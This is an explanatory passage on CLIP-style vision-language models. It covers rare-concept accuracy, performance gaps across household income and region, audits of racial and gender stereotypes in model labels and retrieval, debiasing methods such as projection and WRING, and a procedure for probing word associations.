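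A shared weakness also doesn't prove that the encoder caused the chatbot's error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu et al., 2025) compared chatbots' answers with answers read directly from their own image encoders. The tasks included judging which of two points was nearer the camera and finding the same point in two pictures. The chatbots did much worse than their encoders and often scored close to chance. The visual information was still accessible inside the language model, but the model failed to use it and relied on what it had learned from text.

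If a chatbot miscounts the plates on a table, replacing its encoder may not help, because the error may come from the language model. A probe on the encoder's patch outputs would help to show which one causes the error.

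## Rare objects and unfamiliar homes

The examples so far have used mugs, plates and laptops, which people often photograph and name in captions. Other objects are just as ordinary to the people who use them but seldom appear in the training data, or appear there under another name. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) mentions a project that collected photographs of household objects from around the world and at first received too few pictures of stoves. Some contributors didn't think of the thing they cooked on as a stove.

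Concept frequency is the number of training pairs in which a concept appears. A few concepts appear in a great many pairs, but most appear in very few, a pattern called a long tail.

### Counting a concept

Searching the captions for a word is a poor way to measure concept frequency. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* that a search for "sneaker" misses captions that say "running shoes", and a search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. To fix this, they had ChatGPT list other names for each concept and searched the captions for all of them. They then used a second language model, Llama 2, to discard captions where the name meant something else. This method still misses anything visible in a picture but not mentioned in its caption, such as the mouse next to a keyboard.

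Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, therefore searched the images too. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and searched for each in the captions of several training collections, then used an image-tagging program to search the pictures. They counted an image-caption pair only if they found the concept in both. The program tagged a concept only when its confidence score was fairly high, so the counts are probably too low.

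The picture and its caption shared none of the 4,029 concepts in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a Flickr collection. The researchers also checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand and judged 7% of the LAION pairs and 40.5% of the YFCC pairs to be mismatched. LAION's share is probably low because its makers had already removed pairs with low CLIP match scores.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each. Limiting the number of pairs per search query, as OpenAI did, doesn't remove this long tail of rare concepts. Parashar and colleagues found that over half of the queries in MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of OpenAI's method, had fewer than 50 images.

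### What ten times as many examples buys

Udandarao and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a concept rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the concept's frequency $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

Here $b$ is the gain from having ten times as many examples. This table gives average zero-shot accuracy for concepts grouped by frequency:

| Training data and image encoder | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
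|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Suppose the training data contain 300 examples of a ladle. According to the last row, a concept with about 3,000 examples would score 9 points higher. If $b$ stays at 9, doubling the 300 examples would gain 2.7 points, but adding 300 to a concept that already has 3,000 would gain only about 0.4. Gaining another 9 points would take 30,000 examples in total, hence the "exponential data" in the title. The gain isn't constant, though, and in the same row it is only 3.6 points from the second column of figures to the third.

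These figures compare different concepts, so they don't show how adding examples would affect any one concept. Many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen. The averages also mix label sets of ten names with label sets of a thousand. More pictures of ladles might therefore help less than the formula predicts.

Udandarao and colleagues tested a model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to the test pictures, and models trained on 30 million generated pairs with a different mix of concepts. In both cases, accuracy still rose with the logarithm of frequency. The first test rules out near-copies of the test pictures as the whole explanation. The second partly addresses the concern about difficulty, because the concepts that were rare in the generated data were not simply those that are rare on the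 web.

The title's claim that there is no "zero-shot" ability is harder to support. The larger LAION model was right 60.4% of the time on concepts where the search found no examples, slightly more often than on concepts with one to ten examples. Either the model can recognise some things it has never seen paired with their names, or the search missed examples, and Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that it misses many.

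They also built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including ladles, letter openers, eggnog, and certain birds and aircraft. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 45.3% on it, compared with 75.5% on ImageNet. The gap is smaller for better models, with a large SigLIP model scoring 67.3% on the test and 83.4% on ImageNet.

### The thing and the word for it

When CLIP mislabels a rare object, it may not recognise the object, or it may recognise the object but not the word. A remedy from Parashar and colleagues, who replaced each label with its most frequent synonym in the training captions, helps to distinguish the two. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. The image embedding stays the same, so if the new name fixes the error, the embedding already had the information needed to identify the object.

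In a second experiment, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings of up to 500 LAION images per concept, which they had found by searching for all the synonyms. They combined it with the classifier based on the new names. The results for a small OpenCLIP model (ViT-B/32) were:

| Test | Original names | Common synonyms | Synonyms and trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 63.6% | 65.9% |
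| Flower species | 68.0% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Aircraft models | 16.7% | 18.0% | 29.6% |
| Bird species | 63.8% | 64.0% | 74.0% |

The names caused much of the trouble with flowers. Common synonyms raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and the trained classifier added only 2.2 more. With birds, synonyms hardly helped, but the classifier added 10 points, so the image embeddings contained differences between species that the common names didn't capture. The remaining errors may occur because the embedding lacks the information or because the classifier had too few good examples to find it.

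Some names are misleading as well as rare. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL, which uses a CLIP text encoder, drew an apple with thorns when prompted for a "thorn apple", which is a poisonous flower. It drew the flower correctly when the prompt used its other name, "datura".

A common name can also be a bad label. ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for the tiger, but CLIP could confuse that name with "tabby cat". The researchers therefore discarded any synonym whose text embedding was closer to another label in the test than to its original label. Without this step, accuracy on pet breeds fell from 88.8% to 39.9%.

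Synonyms also only slightly reduced the disadvantage of rare concepts. On ImageNet, the rarest fifth of the classes scored 9.6 points below the rest with the original names and 9.2 points below with synonyms. Across nine test sets, the difference fell from 13.2 points to 10.9. CLIP's accuracy is below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION.

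### The same item in different homes

Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries. It gives each household's monthly income, which ranges from $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) used it to test six older recognition systems and found that their accuracy varied with income. The paper suggested that items such as dish soap look different from home to home, and that toothbrushes appear in unfamiliar places when a house has no bathroom.

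Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP on the collection and divided the photographs into four groups by income. For each item, they ranked all the photographs by their match score with a text such as "This is a photo of a toilet". If an item had 100 photographs, they counted how many of those were in the top 100. For toilet paper, CLIP found 86.5% of the photographs from the richest group, 69.9% and 36.7% from the two middle groups, and 7.3% from the poorest. For toilets and wardrobes, the share also fell from over 80% in the richest group to under 15% in the poorest. Across all items, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest group.

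This way of measuring makes the difference look larger because photographs from rich and poor homes are ranked together. The average match score was 0.256 for the richest group and 0.233 for the poorest, but even that small difference can push most of the poorer homes out of the top results. The figures therefore describe what someone would find when searching a mixed collection, not how often CLIP would mislabel a single photograph.

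*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately a SigLIP model trained on English captions labels the Dollar Street items that correspond to ImageNet classes. The model was right 62.4% of the time for homes with monthly incomes above about $2,000 and 29.9% of the time for homes below $200. So the gap between richer and poorer homes doesn't come only from ranking their photos together.

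### Why frequency is not the whole explanation

"Toilet paper" is a common phrase, so the concept's frequency alone can't explain why CLIP finds so few of the photographs from poor homes. In Dollar Street, the label also covers leaves, grass, newspaper and water. Nwatu and colleagues say one would expect CLIP to do poorly on these pictures. Someone who saw only the leaf wouldn't call it toilet paper either, because the label describes what the household uses it for. Some of the errors may therefore disappear if the label is "leaf" or "newspaper".

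Frequency could still help explain the difference between homes if we counted examples of each form of an object separately. Suppose a collection has 3,000 pairs with toilet paper, of which 2,990 show rolls and 10 show newspaper in a latrine. Based on the frequency table, CLIP should do well on the rolls and badly on the newspaper, although both count as the same concept. Udandarao and colleagues did not count this way, so we can't tell from their data how much of the difference such counts would explain.

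Items in poorer homes may also vary more in appearance. Nwatu and colleagues averaged CLIP's image embeddings for each item in each country and income group, then looked for the most similar averages. By this measure, beds in poor Malawian homes resembled walls in rich French ones, and toilets in poor Nigerian homes resembled backyards in rich Chinese ones. For items in poor homes, 47% of the ten closest matches were unrelated items, compared with 33% for items in rich homes. The researchers take this as evidence of greater variety, but the comparison uses CLIP's own embeddings, so it may instead show that CLIP distinguishes these items poorly or gives too much weight to their surroundings.

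Image quality is another possible cause. Nwatu and colleagues think this is unlikely because image size and resolution are similar across locations, but lighting and camera distance could still differ. Annotators for *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) described how about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs differ from three typical images of the same item. They noted differences in pose, size, style and type, and whether something hid part of the object. Researchers can use such labels to compare rich and poor homes in photographs where the item is equally visible.

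Income is also hard to separate from region in this collection. Most of the European households are in the upper two income groups, and about half of the African ones are in the lower two. All 45 photographs from Canada come from a single home.

### Training on English captions only

A better way to test the role of training data is to change it while keeping the test photographs the same. Pouget and colleagues did this with SigLIP models of the same size, training each on ten billion examples. They trained one only on image-caption pairs in English, as OpenAI did with CLIP, another on pairs in all languages, and a third on the same worldwide images with the captions machine-translated into English. The English-only filter removes images as well as captions, since people tend to describe their homes in their own language.

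| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street items | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE, objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, right photo ranked first | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and worst on the other three tests. They mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. A developer who checks only ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the English-only filter improves the model.

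The overall gain on Dollar Street was small, but it was larger for poorer homes. Training on translated worldwide data reduced the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest groups from 32.5 points to 27.4. This is direct evidence that the training data cause part of the gap, though most of it remained. Without translation, the gain on Dollar Street was within the margin of error. The test labels are in English, and a model whose training is split among many languages gets fewer examples of English words.

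Linear probes gave a clearer result because they don't use the text encoder. Trained on 25 photographs per country from GeoDE, a probe identified the country of a new photograph 23.2% of the time using the English-only model and 37.1% of the time using the model trained on worldwide data. The English-only image encoder had evidently kept less of the information that distinguishes places. But the probe may rely on buildings or plants in the background, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model recognises the objects.

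Pouget and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the trade-off. They trained a model on the translated worldwide data for five sixths of training and on English pairs for the rest. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher. Starting with English and ending with worldwide data gave similar accuracy on landmarks but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 68.5%.

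### Newer models and worldwide data

This trade-off may disappear in larger models. In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on image-text pairs from around the world. Meta reports that the ViT-H/14 version, which is much larger than the models Pouget and colleagues used, scores 0.8% higher on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. It also reaches 50.2% on Babel-ImageNet, which has labels in many languages. These results show that worldwide data need not lower accuracy on English tests, but they don't measure how well the model recognises items in poorer homes.

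*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found that increasing the training data to 100 billion examples brought little further improvement on common Western-oriented tests. Gains were larger on tests of cultural diversity, since a larger collection contains more examples of rare concepts. The paper warns that filtering the data by CLIP's match scores may reduce this diversity. If CLIP gives low scores to photos of household items from poor homes, as it did on Dollar Street, such a filter will tend to remove those photos from the next model's training data.

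A larger encoder can't make up for missing examples, according to *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026). The study compared the parts of street scenes a model picked out for queries in other languages with those it picked out for English queries. With a larger model, the results for Arabic and Simplified Chinese moved closer to those for English, but the results for Basque and Luxembourgish moved further away. The study doesn't show which answers were right, because it measures agreement with English.

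SigLIP 2 was trained on multilingual but mostly English data. Tschannen and colleagues compared its Dollar Street accuracy across income groups. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.6 points smaller than for the first SigLIP at the same model size and resolution, and it was still 28.1 points for the largest SigLIP 2 model.

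## Stereotypes attached to people

When CLIP fails to recognise a stove in a poor household, someone who knows the stove can correct the label from the photograph. But if CLIP labels a photograph of a face "criminal", the photograph can't support the label even if it happens to be true, because a face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime. The same applies to "doctor" when the picture shows only a face, although a white coat and a stethoscope would be some evidence.

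Accuracy can't measure errors of this kind, because the photographs have no correct label. CLIP still picks one of the labels it is given, so if "criminal" is among them, CLIP will assign it to some faces. Researchers therefore measure whether CLIP assigns such labels to some groups of people more often than to others.

### The FairFace audit

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's own audit of the model. The researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender. The labels named seven racial groups, with separate labels for men and women. The researchers added three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

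CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the photographs and to about 14% of those of Black people. The rate was below 8% for every other group:

| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

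Labeling people as non-human repeats an old racist insult. CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to white faces, which doesn't match the stereotype one might expect. It gave those labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

The other labels in the set may explain part of this pattern. CLIP chooses "criminal" only if that label scores higher than labels such as "white man". *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that CLIP matches white people with the label "white" less strongly than it matches other groups with theirs. People seldom mention that someone in a photograph is white, so CLIP's training data contains few examples of that match. If the correct label scores low, CLIP can choose "criminal" even when its score is fairly low too. The high rate for white faces and the low rate for East Asian faces are therefore poor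 evidence of whether CLIP links either group with crime.

Young people were the most likely to receive one of the seven added labels, so OpenAI repeated the test with "child" added to the list. The share given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 30.3% to 2.3% for children under three, from 35.0% to 4.3% for those aged three to nine, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged ten to nineteen. It barely changed for adults. Apart from the seven added labels, the original list had only "man" and "woman" labels, so none fit a toddler. Adding "child" changed which label scored highest, as a better label did for the desk in the bedroom, but it didn't change the match score between the toddler's face and "thief".

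A second experiment used official portraits of members of the US Congress and a long list of labels from commercial image-recognition services. CLIP returned every label whose probability exceeded a threshold, and a developer can hide or expose a stereotype by changing that threshold. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. At 4%, the most common labels for both sexes were words like "lawmaker", though "executive" and "doctor" still went mostly to men.

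### The embedding association test

Researchers measure associations directly from the match scores, so the result doesn't depend on which label scores highest. The usual method is the embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan developed for word embeddings in 2017 and modelled on a psychological test of human biases. A version for CLIP needs two sets of target images, $X$ and $Y$, such as photographs of men and of women, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as "engineer" and "programmer" for $A$ and "nurse" and "housekeeper" for $B$.

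1. For each image, average the match scores with the words in $A$, and do the same for $B$.
2. Subtract the second average from the first to get the image's association, $a(x)$.
3. Compare the average association of the two sets of images, and divide by the standard deviation over all the images. This gives the effect size:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_X - \bar a_Y}{\text{std}_{x\in X\cup Y}\;a(x)}$$

4. Divide the same images into two groups in every other possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large. This is the permutation test, and the resulting share is the p-value.

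With three photographs in each set and invented scores, the first two steps could give:

| Photograph | Average score with $A$ | Average score with $B$ | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Man 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Man 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Woman 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Woman 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Woman 3 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

The men average 0.017 and the women −0.007, a difference of 0.023 when calculated from the unrounded averages. The standard deviation of the six associations is 0.019, so the effect size is about 1.25, which is large by the usual convention (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). But two of the 20 ways to split six photographs into two groups of three give a difference at least this large, so the p-value is 10% and the effect could easily be chance.

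The modality gap does little harm here because the subtraction cancels it. A bigger problem is that the effect size has no unit. If all the associations in the table were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.25, but the differences would almost never change a label.

### Gender and occupations

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, combined labelling with an association test. They searched Google for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine world regions and collected 1,260 images. A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) then assigned each person one of 100 occupations and, separately, one of 308 adjectives.

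The most frequent occupation labels for men were chief executive officer, musician, hairdresser, filmmaker and engineer. For women they were beautician, housekeeper, jewellery maker, librarian and student. "Beautician" and "housekeeper" made up 43% of the labels for women, although only a small minority of women do either job. Because only the top label is chosen, most women would be labelled "housekeeper" even if it scored only slightly higher than 99 other jobs for each of them. Make-up, clothing or poses may also explain some of the labels, since image searches return many posed photographs and the study did not control for these factors.

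For the association test, Mandal and colleagues compared the labels CLIP had given most often to each gender with words such as "he", "father", "she" and "mother". Both the labels and the words are text, so the test shows whether the labels for women lie closer to female words in the text encoder. It doesn't measure how well photographs match words. The paper's table gives effect sizes of 1.47 for occupations and 0.94 for adjectives, while its text gives 1.96 and 0.21. The effect for occupations is large in both versions, but the figures for adjectives disagree, and without a permutation test we can't tell whether chance could explain either effect. Before division by the standard deviation, the differences were only 0.006 to 0.009.

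The more strongly CLIP associated an occupation with men, the higher its median salary in the United States (a correlation of 0.68) and the lower its share of women (−0.78). Mandal and colleagues conclude that CLIP mirrors inequalities in the workforce. Without other evidence, such statistics may improve a model's guess, as snow does when a polar bear is blurry. More visible fur can outweigh the snow, but a closer view of a face will never show the person's job, so the guess depends on the person's group alone and is the same for everyone in it.

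### Searching for a "terrorist"

Hamidieh and colleagues tested many more words by working in the other direction, looking at which faces CLIP retrieved for each word. Their list, So-B-IT (short for Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), has 374 words on subjects such as crime, occupation, religion, appearance and behaviour. They put each word into a phrase like "a photo of an ambitious person", used CLIP to rank the FairFace photographs by match score, and examined the race and gender of the people in the top 100.

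They summarise the mix with normalised entropy. If $p_g$ is the share of the top 100 from group $g$ and there are $G$ groups,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log G}\sum_g p_g\log p_g$$

This is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when every face comes from one group. A second measure is a group's average match score with the phrase minus the average for everyone else, divided by the standard deviation over all the photographs. Like the effect size above, it is in units of standard deviations.

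In the OpenCLIP model, "terrorist" had a score of 1.05 with Middle Eastern faces, meaning these faces scored about one standard deviation above the rest on average. "Felon" was the crime-related word most associated with Black faces, at 0.37, and "psychopath" with white faces, at 0.32. Among words for behaviour, "ambitious" was most associated with men (0.53) and "bossy" with women (0.60). In a search for "homemaker", more than half of the photographs showed Indian women, who would make up about 7% if all fourteen combinations of race and gender appeared equally.

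The top 100 can look far more one-sided than the averages. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped distributions of match scores, and their averages differ by half a standard deviation. Most of the scores overlap, but about 85% of the top thousandth come from the higher-scoring group. The top 100 of FairFace's 108,501 photographs are about a thousandth of the total. So the retrieval test is a good model of an image search, where people see only the first results, but it exaggerates how differently CLIP scores typical faces from the two groups.

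Some of the measured bias also comes from the meaning of the words. The occupation most associated with men was "delivery man", and the one most associated with women was "princess". The method counts any uneven mix of men and women as bias, even for words like these, where an even mix would be strange. The faces also differ in expression, make-up and beards, as well as in race and gender, and a scowl might raise the score for "bossy". These differences are another possible explanation for an association, although Hamidieh and colleagues argue that a photograph of just a face leaves the model's own bias as the only one.

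Hamidieh and colleagues compared four CLIP models. Gender bias was strongest for occupations in all four, while racial bias was strongest for words about religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP had the least racial bias and the most gender bias.

The training captions are a likely source of these associations. Radford and colleagues warned in 2021 that a model trained on unfiltered image-text pairs from the internet learns many social biases. Hamidieh and colleagues selected captions from LAION-400M that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of the captions with "nurse" and 72% of those with "maid", and male in 74% of those with "CEO". These counts are consistent with the associations, but the OpenCLIP model in the study was trained on the larger LAION-2B, and nobody retrained it on balanced captions to see whether the associations would disappear.

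### A robot that acts on the score

CLIP's associations can also affect what a robot does. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP to match commands to objects. The objects were blocks with photographs of faces on them, and the commands included packing the "doctor" or the "criminal" into a box. The robot picked blocks showing Black men more often than white men for "criminal", and women less often than men for "doctor".

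No block was the right one, so the sensible response was to do nothing. Instead, the control system picked the location with the highest score, much as zero-shot classification picks the highest-scoring label. The commands were deliberately provocative, and a household robot may never receive one like them, but the experiment shows that a small difference in scores can completely change what a robot does.

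### Removing an association by projection

If gender has its own directions in the embedding space, removing them should stop it from influencing the match score. This is the idea behind projection. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses a refined version and reports that it reduces bias without any further training or data. In the simplest form, one finds the directions for "man" and "woman", subtracts the part of a query's embedding $v$ that lies in the space they span, and scales the rest back to length 1. With $P$ for the projection onto that space:

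$$v_{\text{proj}} = \frac{v - Pv}{\lVert v - Pv\rVert}$$

Removing one bias can strengthen another, however. Of the four models Hamidieh and colleagues compared, a CLIP model that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. "Ambitious" and "rich" became more strongly associated with white people, and the gap between Middle Eastern men and women for "terrorist" widened. This model used adversarial training rather than projection. Its image encoder was a ViT-B/16, while the ordinary model's was a ViT-B/32, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

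Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, explain how projection can have the same effect. They define a query's bias as the difference between its cosine similarities with two groups. If race lies at right angles to gender, subtracting the gender part doesn't touch the racial part, but the rescaling enlarges it:

$$\text{racial bias after} = \frac{\text{racial bias before}}{\lVert v - Pv\rVert}$$

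The divisor is below 1 whenever the query had any gender component, so the racial bias grows if the gender and race concepts are at right angles. If they are not, a second term can raise or lower the bias. "You inadvertently squish everything around," Gerych told MIT News in *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*.

His group's alternative, WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), turns the gender part instead of deleting it. It replaces $Pv$ with a vector of the same length that has equal similarity to "man" and "woman":

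$$v_{\text{WRING}} = v - Pv + \lVert Pv\rVert\,w, \qquad w\cdot c_{\text{man}} = w\cdot c_{\text{woman}}$$

Here $w$ has length 1 and lies in the same gender space. In a simplified space where the first coordinate is "man", the second is "woman" and the third is everything else, a query might change like this:

| Query embedding | Man | Woman | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
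| After projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After WRING | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Both methods make the query neutral between men and women. Projection also raises the last coordinate by a quarter, so a racial bias of 0.10 in that coordinate becomes 0.125, while WRING leaves it at 0.10.

The enlargement alone can't change which photographs a search returns, because it multiplies every photograph's score for that query by the same number. It matters when a user compares several labels, since each label's scores are enlarged by a different amount. Search results change order because, once gender no longer contributes to the scores, the remaining differences have more influence on the ranking. The formula therefore explains only part of the problem, and the experiments are needed to measure how large it is in practice.

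### How well WRING works

Gerych and colleagues tested the methods on FairFace, on photographs of celebrities from CelebA and on generated pictures of dogs from Spawrious. They removed one concept, ranked the images for words such as those in So-B-IT and looked at the top results. The bias is the largest gap between a group's share of these results and its share of the whole dataset. These are some of the results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, in percentage points:

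| Dataset and words | Concept removed | Its bias: original | Projection | WRING | Change in the other bias: projection | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, appearance | Gender | 8.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| FairFace, behaviour | Race | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| CelebA, behaviour | Gender | 17.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| CelebA, behaviour | Race | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
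| Spawrious, "dangerous" | Background | 21.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The "other bias" is race when the method removes gender, gender when it removes race, and dog breed when it removes the background. WRING reduced the target bias about as much as projection did and usually changed the other bias far less. The last two columns show only the size of the change, which could be an increase or a decrease. The 20.5-point change in the fourth row must be an increase, because the gender bias started at 17.7 points and couldn't have fallen by more than that. That row is less reliable because CelebA has no race labels, so the researchers used CLIP's own predictions of race.

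The methods worked best when the researchers found the directions by averaging photographs that people had labelled by group. Directions found from text alone removed little bias. Averaged over the experiments with this model, projection with text directions lowered the targeted bias only from 0.167 to 0.150 and left the other bias almost unchanged. Projection with image directions lowered the targeted bias to 0.048 but raised the other by about 27%. Neither method requires retraining the model, but the better results require labelled photographs, and someone must already know which bias to look for.

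The advantage of WRING is less clear in classification. When Gerych and colleagues removed gender from CLIP and had it identify hair colour in CelebA, accuracy for the gender with the worse results rose from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and 80.6% with WRING. But the accuracy gap between skin tones, which neither method was meant to change, grew from 5.3 points to 6.4 with projection and 8.9 with WRING. In searches for clothing, a small CLIP model's accuracy at finding tops fell from 43.8% to 14.1% when WRING was applied with text directions for season, although Gerych and colleagues say that WRING maintains accuracy in these searches. So far WRING applies only to models like CLIP, and Gerych told MIT News that the next step is to extend it to generative language models.

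### Whether association scores predict behaviour

Most of these methods score words and images that the researchers chose, and other choices can give different results. Mandal and colleagues kept the same occupation labels and changed only the words for gender. The effect size was 1.23 with words like "he" and "woman" and 1.64 with family words like "father" and "sister". For adjectives, the same change raised it from 0.70 to 1.10, so whether the effect counts as large can depend on the choice of words.

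The choice of images also affects the results. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only short captions and close-up faces that crowdworkers had labelled by race and gender, and that real searches may involve neither. In a photograph of a hospital ward, the uniform, the bed and the equipment all affect the match with "doctor", and the person's gender may matter much less than it does in a portrait. Gender could also matter more, if the uniform matches "doctor" and "nurse" almost equally well.

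The hair-colour experiment is some evidence that associations affect results in practice, because neutralising gender made CLIP more accurate for the group it had classified least accurately. It doesn't show that a model with a higher association score will make more such errors, and no score from a list of adjectives can establish that for a particular application. An archive that sorts staff photographs into "doctor" and "nurse" could test this more directly by running those two labels on photographs of men and women in the same uniforms, whose real jobs are known, and comparing the errors for each gender.

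## Finding a word's associations from the model's scores

The tests on photographs of people start with a suspicion, such as that CLIP links "nurse" with women. Someone who wonders why CLIP keeps labelling other rooms "kitchen" may not have one. They can use the model's embeddings and match scores to find which concepts are close to "kitchen", then check whether those concepts cause the errors. They need to run the model but don't need to look inside it.

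### A procedure for "kitchen"

The procedure has five steps, and each rules out a different false explanation.

1. Put the word into several templates, such as "a photo of a kitchen" and "a kitchen in someone's home", and average the text embeddings. Otherwise an association may come from the phrasing, since even an added full stop can change what CLIP returns.
2. Rank a varied set of images by their match scores with this embedding. Separately, rank a long list of candidate words by the cosine similarity between their text embeddings and this one. The images should include workshops, gardens, other rooms and homes from several countries. If they all showed modern kitchens, the ranking couldn't reveal that a workshop scores highly too.
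3. Subtract each candidate's average score with several hundred unrelated words. Some texts and images score fairly high with everything and would otherwise appear near the top of every list.
4. Repeat the ranking for neutral words, such as "thing" and "Tuesday". Every ranking has a top, so the highest results for "Tuesday" give an idea of what chance produces. Repeating it for other rooms also shows whether an association belongs to kitchens or to rooms in general.
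5. Test the top associations on images that contain one thing without the other, such as an apron in a workshop and a kitchen without an apron. This separates association from correct recognition, because a photograph of a cook in an apron may score highly simply because it shows a kitchen.

Step 3 gives each candidate $c$ an adjusted score. With $s(w,c)$ for the cosine similarity between the word $w$ and the candidate, and $R$ for the set of unrelated words:

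$$a(w,c) = s(w,c) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} s(r,c)$$

If the candidate is an image, the subtraction also removes most of the offset from the modality gap, which affects both terms. The results for four candidate words might look like this (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Candidate | Similarity with "kitchen" | Average with unrelated words | Adjusted, "kitchen" | Adjusted, "bedroom" |
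|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stove" | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| "interior" | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| "apron" | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| "laptop" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Before the adjustment, "interior" ranks above "apron", but it is fairly close to most words, and "bedroom" attracts it just as strongly. If the best candidate for "Tuesday" reaches 0.08, the 0.05 for "laptop" could easily be chance. That leaves "stove" and "apron". A stove is good evidence of a kitchen, so the apron is the more interesting one to test. Average match scores with "kitchen" on four groups of photographs might be:

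| | With an apron | Without an apron |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Workshop | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The apron raises the score by 0.04 in a workshop, where there is no kitchen, so this is an association. In a real kitchen it adds only 0.01. Whether it causes a wrong label depends on the other labels and how the apron changes their scores. Photographing the same workshop with and without the apron is best, because workshops where people wear aprons may also differ in other ways.

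For some subjects, a list of candidates can cover nearly every possibility. *Hues and Cues* (2025) did this for colour, using the 480 coloured squares of a board game. The researchers gave CLIP each square as a plain patch of colour, ranked the patches for 34 words and kept the five highest-ranked for each word. They compared these with the colours six people chose for the same words. Six people are too few to show how much human answers vary, but the comparison helps distinguish a peculiarity of the model from an association that people share.

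### Why a list of words and a list of images can disagree

The procedure produces a list of texts that lie close to "kitchen" and a list of images that match it. Zero-shot classification uses only match scores between images and texts, so the closeness of two texts doesn't prove that either raises the other's score on a photograph.

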